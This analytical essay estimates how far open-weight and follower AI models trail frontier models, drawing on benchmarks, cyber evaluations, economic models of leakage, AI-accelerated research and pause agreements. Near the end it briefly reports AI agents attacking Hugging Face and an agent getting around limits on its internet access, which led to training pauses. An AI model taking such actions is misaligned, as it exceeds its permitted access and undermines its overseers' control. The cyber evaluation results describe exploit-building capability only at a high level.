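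Epoch also calculates the lag for each day of a period and takes the average. The daily lag grows until a better open model comes out. If an open model is three months behind at release and no better one appears for another three months, the lag reaches six months and averages four and a half.

By this method, open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. The figure rises to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score. Epoch AI earlier found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the difference between the two ways of calculating the 2026 figure, so it's weak evidence that leads are getting longer.

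Governments have paid particular attention to hacking, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

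AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

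Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind in AISI's tests, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. But two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will match them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. Lyptus Research separately estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

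Estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of two. The table adds results from CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, and from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which applies the simple formula to Artificial Analysis's scores.

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
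| AISI, short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch's index, simple formula | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

The lag for Chinese models, open or closed, has varied even more. Epoch AI found that they trailed American models by an average of seven months after 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

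Early leads were probably longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test called WeirdML, an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1, the first strong open model to work through problems at length, came only four months after OpenAI's first model of this kind, though it didn't fully catch up.

All these lags are short by the standards of older industries. Managers in the Yale survey thought copying a major new product usually took one to three years.

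### Do the followers' scores hold up?

Developers can train their models for well-known tests, so tests that nobody outside the evaluator has seen are a better guide to a model's ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes one such test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden checks measure how well the new version works.

| Test (scores in per cent) | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
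|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, rewriting programs | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME, school mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

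Training for the public tests is one possible reason for the contrast. The science and mathematics tests are also saturated, meaning that the best models all score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. PortBench may also require skills that the followers lack, whether or not anyone has seen the questions.

CAISI found a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4, which was roughly level with leading American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report but behind on several others. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It put the overall lag at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

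CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, but Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and that its own four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models were about seven months behind on a test Epoch AI built from photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Artificial Analysis has started keeping more of its test material private to make its index harder to game. Swift's view that the lead has stayed within roughly three to six months may therefore rely on scores that make the followers look closer than they are.

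Published estimates of the lag also leave out models that developers don't sell to the public. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. An open-weight model that is four months behind the best model on sale could be much further behind the best model in existence. Followers may have unreleased models too, but a company that publishes its weights has less reason to hold back its best one.

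The gap looks wider when evaluators include the restricted models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators also asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest models managed to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and K3 in none.

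Scores can also be a poor guide to paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation when it was released, but nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that produced Anthropic's revenue. If they are right, the followers have gained more ground in useful work since R1 than in test scores, where the lag has hardly changed.

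### What the lag reveals about leakage

These measurements provide rough numbers for the simple model of catching up, in which the lag is (1 − *u*/*v*)/*d*, where *v* is the leader's yearly progress, *u* is what the follower gains from its own research, and *d* is the rate at which diffusion closes the gap.

The best models have gained about 15 points a year on Epoch's index since April 2024, according to Epoch figures relayed by AIgazine. At that speed, a lag of four months, or a third of a year, means a gap of 5 points. The model then requires that:

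(1 − u/15) / d = 1/3

One equation can't determine both how much research a follower does itself and how quickly it learns from the leader. A follower could do most of its own research and learn slowly, or do little research and learn very quickly. Each row below gives the same four-month lag.

| Own research *u* (points a year) | Leakage rate *d* | Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Gap grows without diffusion by | Time to catch a leader that stops |
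|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 20% | 3 points a year | 4.5 months |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 7.5 points a year | 5.5 months |
| 3 | 2.4 | 80% | 12 points a year | 8 months |

The lag alone therefore can't show whether Chinese developers' progress comes mainly from distillation and other leaks. A perfect defence against copying would widen the gap by only about 3 points a year if the top row is right, but by four times as much if the bottom row is.

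A sudden change in leakage could help distinguish these cases. If leading developers halved leakage, the lag would eventually double to eight months in every row, but at different speeds. After one year, the gap would be 6.3 points in the top row and 8.5 in the bottom one, but this difference of about 2 points is much smaller than the margin of error on a single model's score.

The leakage estimate also depends on the choice of a four-month lag. Epoch measured the average gap between the best closed and open models directly and got 8 points, with a likely range of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, that is a little over six months of progress, which agrees with Epoch's stricter estimate of the lag. If the follower's own research adds 7.5 points a year, this different definition of "caught up" lowers the leakage rate by more than a third, from 1.5 to about 0.9.

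### Will cheap models converge on the frontier?

The leading developers spend more on computing power every year, and so do many of their followers, though from a lower level. DeepSeek used about three times as much computing to train V4 Pro in 2026 as it had for V3, according to estimates in Epoch's data. A developer with a small, fixed budget might therefore fall further behind.

In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued the opposite. They predicted that "meek models", trained on a constant budget, would eventually perform about as well as the most expensive ones. Better chips and training methods let a fixed budget buy more effective computing each year, while a frontier developer gets the same improvements and also spends more. A model's prediction error, or loss, falls as its effective computing *C* rises, so the difference between the two is:

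ΔL = A × C_meek^(−α) − A × C_frontier^(−α)

*A* and α are positive constants. As both amounts of computing grow, both terms and the difference between them shrink towards zero. The frontier model gets close to the limit first, but then has little left to gain.

Some of the same researchers have since shown that this conclusion depends on how one measures performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the models converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100. On most measures without a limit, they converge only if performance grows more slowly than log(log *C*), which itself grows extremely slowly.

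On a score with no upper limit, a lead can keep growing. If each tenfold increase in computing adds 10 points, and the frontier model's advantage in computing grows tenfold every five years, its lead grows by 10 points every five years. Capability indexes like Epoch's seem to behave roughly like this, so a developer on a fixed budget could fall steadily behind on the index while catching up on individual tests.

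The length of task a model can complete is another measure with no upper limit. If a model makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps, and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.693/ε steps. In a made-up example, the leader's error rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.04 per cent.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
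| Success on a 10-step task, before | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 point |
| Success on a 10-step task, after | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.3 points |
| Longest task with an even chance, before | 693 steps | 346 steps | 347 steps |
| Longest task with an even chance, after | 6,931 steps | 1,733 steps | 5,198 steps |

Both gaps are between the same two models. A programmer who checks the work every few hours will soon hardly notice which model wrote it, but one who wants to hand over a whole project will still pay for the leading model. Fogelson and colleagues compare this with chess, where a program on a cheap phone can now beat any human but can still lose to a stronger program.

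The argument is about the long run, so it may not help a small developer much now. Even where models eventually converge, the gap between them usually widens first, and closing it could take many years. The argument also assumes that everyone benefits from better training methods. If leaders keep their best methods secret, followers will take longer to catch up, though they still will as long as some progress reaches them. And where only the best model can win, as in bidding for a contract, even a tiny lead may be worth a great deal.

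Measured lags can't test the prediction properly, because the open-weight developers in these comparisons have not kept their budgets fixed. The closest evidence is about the cost of running a model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best performance available a year or less earlier. But developers often distil small models from large ones, so a model that is cheap to run may still depend on expensive research.

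The most worrying cases for governments are tasks that a model only has to do well enough, such as turning a known software flaw into an attack. Once a cheap model can do this reliably, a better model elsewhere does not make it less dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this using security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Limits on a follower's computing power can delay this kind of ability, but Fogelson and colleagues expect the follower to reach it eventually if its chips and methods keep improving.

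## Whether AI research by AI could make a lead last

Leakage has kept leads short in AI so far, but AI developers have an advantage that no earlier laboratory had. Unlike a transistor, a leading AI model can help its owner invent the next one by writing code, running experiments and looking for better training methods. If a better model speeds up its owner's research, the leading developer will also advance fastest, and its lead should grow.

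People often call this recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how strong the effect must be to count. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American lab will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI models.

### When a gap grows in spite of leaks

In the simple model of catching up, the gap *G* grows with the leader's speed *v* and shrinks with the follower's own research *u* and the leakage rate *d*. Better AI tools can raise *v* in the same way as a research budget that grows with the lead. Suppose that each point of lead adds *r* points a year:

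v = b + r × G

Here *b* is the leader's speed when it has no lead. The gap changes at this rate:

dG/dt = (b − u) + (r − d) × G

If *r* is smaller than *d*, the gap settles at (b − u)/(d − r). If *r* is larger, each extra point of lead adds more speed than leakage takes away, and the gap keeps growing, though if *b* is less than *u*, this requires a head start of more than (u − b)/(r − d) points. If a lead brings more income as well as better tools, the two effects add.

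In this example, a follower gains 7.5 points a year from its own research, and the leakage rate is 1.5. These numbers fit the recent four-month lag of open-weight models. The leader starts 5 points ahead and would gain 12.5 points a year if it had no lead.

| Extra speed per point of lead, *r* | Gap after two years | Lag after two years | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 points | 4 months | Stays at 5 points |
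| 1.0 | 8 points | 4.8 months | Settles at 10 points |
| 1.5 | 15 points | 5.4 months | Grows by 5 points a year |
| 2.0 | 31 points | 5.7 months | Grows faster and faster |

When *r* is 2, the gap in capability grows sixfold in two years, but the follower is still less than six months behind. The follower speeds up too, because it learns more from the leader as the gap widens. In this example, the lag never exceeds about seven months, however large the gap becomes.

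This result assumes that the follower can always absorb the same share of what the leader knows. A follower that falls far behind may lack the skill or the chips to use the leader's methods, and then the lag would grow too.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

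Claude's share of the work is different from how much it speeds the work up. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but Anthropic says it has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

Large gains in one task can add much less to overall output, as programming shows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from asking chatbots for short pieces of code to letting agents write entire files. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, so review has become the bottleneck.

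OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's AI use cost almost nothing in February and about $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The chart does not show how much the researchers discovered with the AI.

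METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested their ability to do research more directly. It used a contest whose goal was to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that contest, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement had taken people about 16 hours of work. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the training process and budgets of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions.

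That may partly be because people had already found the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If those observers are right, a new model may give its owner a burst of progress that soon fades, and a follower with a similar model can make the same improvements a few months later.

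*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to combine this evidence. It analyzes when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. The answer depends on the product of three effects: how much a better model adds to research effort, how much extra effort improves training methods, and how much better methods improve the next model.

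They calculate that each gain in training efficiency would lead to another at least as large only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, three-fifths of that threshold. At that rate, if a lab made training 10 per cent more efficient, the resulting better models would help it find another 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent and so on, for a total of about 25 per cent.

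The 9 per cent estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and these reports vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was roughly 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

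Their threshold is for whether progress accelerates, not whether the leader pulls away, but their estimate allows a rough guess at *r*. If a leader gains 15 points a year and each extra point makes its research 9 per cent more productive, *r* is at most about 15 × 0.09, or 1.35. At 15 per cent a point, *r* could be as high as 2.25. The true figure is probably lower in both cases, because some of the leader's progress comes from buying more computing power.

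A value of 1.35 is below the leakage rate of 1.5 in the example. But a leakage rate of 0.6 also fits the four-month lag if followers do most of their own research, so the comparison is inconclusive. The history of the lag is some evidence that the leakage rate *d* has been larger than *r*. If *r* had been larger for long, the gap would probably have grown out of control or disappeared, and neither has happened.

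### Can followers use the same tools?

*r* depends on the leader having better tools than its followers. If a follower can buy access to the leader's model, it gets some of the same help. Suppose *r* would be 2 if the leader kept its model to itself, but a follower that buys access gets half the benefit. The effective *r* then falls to 1, and the gap settles at 10 points instead of growing without limit. AI may also raise *d* by making copying easier, for example by helping a follower reconstruct a method from a few published results.

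In March 2026 there was little sign that any developer was pulling away. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI, Google and then OpenAI with 1,481. The 22-point gap means people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model did grow, from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent. These votes may miss differences in research ability, and they came before the large gains of the following months.

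Computing power may limit how much AI systems can contribute to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. A lab with 100,000 AI researchers and the same number of chips would have far more ideas than it could test, and it would need some of those chips to run the researchers. In that case the developer with the most chips would gain most, even if its model was slightly worse than a rival's.

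Nobody knows how well clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. One study measuring this was inconclusive. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks shortages of chips or energy are unlikely to stall progress, because it has seen no slowdown so far.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 100 to 55, and would fall only to 50 if that process became free. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts. They also note that AI may become very good at improving algorithms while improving more slowly at the work customers pay for. A developer with a long lead in research could then have only a short lead in the market.

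Methods that AI discovers can leak as easily as methods that people discover. A lab that relies on AI researchers might need fewer employees who know its secrets, so rivals would gain less by hiring its staff. But anyone who stole the model's weights would be able to run the same AI researchers, as well as the lab's product.

### Keeping the best model in-house

A developer can keep a model from its rivals by not selling it. Rivals then can't train on the model's answers or use it in their own research, so *d* falls and the leader keeps the full benefit of *r*. But the developer loses revenue that could have paid for chips and staff. If withholding a model cut sales by a tenth at a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, the company would lose about $1.7 billion a quarter. It would also learn less about how the model fails when millions of people use it.

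Developers restricted several models in 2026, mainly because they feared how people might use them. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September, and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Blocking some requests gives up less revenue than withholding a whole model, but it also gives rivals many more answers to learn from.

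Whether withholding a model makes people safer depends on who can get a similar one elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares skilled attackers, who may steal or copy a restricted model, with defenders such as small software teams, who usually can't. Under the paper's assumed baseline, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years.

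The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is:

e^(−λt)

λ is 1 divided by the group's average waiting time. After one year, 39 per cent of skilled attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would still be without a substitute. Publishing the weights at the start would therefore have given more new access to defenders.

A developer may still have good reason not to publish. Casual attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so publication helps nearly all of them, and nobody can take back the weights afterwards. Commey finds that each policy in the paper, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

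One of these policies gives selected defenders access before a public release. This works only if they put protection in place before the release and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders need three months on average and get access six months before the release. With the baseline figure for attackers, the defenders have about a 74 per cent chance of finishing in time.

In this model, a private developer weighs its profit against only part of the harm its decision causes. It may therefore publish an AI model that society would want it to withhold, or withhold one that defenders need. If well-funded competitors can find substitutes as quickly as skilled attackers can, withholding an AI model will delay small rivals the most.

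### What a pause costs the leader

A lead gives a developer time to be careful. It can spend longer testing a model, fix a fault or stop training for a while, and still be ahead when it starts again. Gan derives how long a leader can stop before a follower catches it. In the notation used here:

T = ln(1 + d × G/u) / d

With *u* at 7.5, *d* at 1.5 and a gap of 5 points, this is ln 2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.46 years, so the leader has about five and a half months. This is longer than the follower's four-month lag because the follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes.

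A leader can also slow down without stopping:

| Leader's speed | What happens to its 5-point lead |
|---|---|
| 15 points a year | Stays at 5 points |
| 7.5 points a year | Halves every 5.5 months but never quite disappears |
| 3.75 points a year | Disappears after about 9 months |
| 0 | Disappears after about 5.5 months |

In this model, a short pause reduces the lead only slightly. Two weeks without progress lower it from 5 points to 4.4. If the leader then returns to full speed, it regains half of the loss in about five and a half months.

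OpenAI paused for about this long in the summer of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and the model went to the top of Epoch's index, though OpenAI might have been further ahead without the pause.

OpenAI's next pause had no fixed end. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. An open-ended pause is much riskier for a leader than a fixed one, because rivals could catch up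 before it ends.

Anthropic has made this concern part of its policy. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that it dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the equation, since a company with no lead falls behind as soon as it stops.

But the policy allows a pause mainly when competition is weak, even though companies are more tempted to take risks when it is strong. Since early 2024, the median leading model has stayed in front for only about seven weeks. If two developers are level and each waits for a significant lead before pausing, neither will pause. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a way to slow or pause development worldwide that outsiders could verify.

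If AI research by AI does widen the gap, a leader could be much more careful without losing its lead. In the example where *r* is 2, the leader is 31 points ahead after two years. If it stopped then, the follower would need almost 16 months to catch up, even though it was less than six months behind. Catching up would take less time if the follower's own models had also sped up its research.

### Agreements to pause together

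If two countries stop together, neither has to use up its lead, but one might continue in secret. Gan models this risk for a leader and a follower that agree to stop for 36 months while continuing safety research.

Each country's result has an assumed value. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that nobody discovers in time 3.2. A country that gets caught ends up in the race. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, cheating is worth:

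1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

This is less than 2.5 if *p* is more than 32 per cent. Inspectors therefore have to catch enough cheats before the follower overtakes, but they don't have to catch every one.

Inspectors have less time to catch cheating the longer the pause lasts, because computing power continues to grow and a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. One that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to work harder as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

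Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. An agreement also lasts longer if both countries commit to the same safety research, because cooperation is then worth more to each. Countries that are closer to each other have less time to respond. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months.

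Gan chose the values of peace, racing and inspection to illustrate the argument, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In the model's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first. The most robust result seems to be that a pause becomes harder to police as computing power grows, even when the visible gap stays the same.

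### Is a lead of months worth a race?

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI leads last for months rather than decades, so a country that gives up safety for speed takes on lasting risks for a brief advantage. The paper responds to politicians and companies who argue that governments should remove safety rules so that their country's developers can gain and keep a lead.

Abiri's main evidence is the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. On a ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gap shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China.

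These figures make the lead look less durable than it was, because MMLU was already close to saturated and the comparison ends near the point where the gap was narrowest. On Epoch's index, the American lead grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to 9 by November. But the measured lag for Chinese models has stayed between 4 and 14 months, which supports Abiri's claim about time.

Supporters of a race can reply that self-improving AI would make a small lead permanent. Abiri attributes a version of this argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and answers it with the history of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology. Abiri argues that early rules in these fields gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. That history is a weak guide, because a chemical weapon doesn't help its owner design the next one. The estimates of research feedback are a better reply. They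 suggest that AI doesn't yet speed up research enough for progress to accelerate by itself, though they don't rule this out for the future.

Even a short lead could be decisive if capabilities were growing fast enough. Abiri accepts that deregulation might be rational if a year of superiority gave a country a decisive advantage, such as a breakthrough in defence. In the example above, a leader less than six months ahead had a capability gap six times its original size. Whether a lead is worth racing for therefore depends on what the leader could do with it that its rival couldn't undo later, as well as on its length in months.

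A short lead also limits cautious developers, because a leader only about five months ahead of a rival can't spend a year on safety alone without falling behind. Abiri therefore wants countries to agree on rules that each can verify. Such rules would face the same difficulty as the pause in Gan's model, since inspectors would have to discover a secret advance while the other side still had time to respond.
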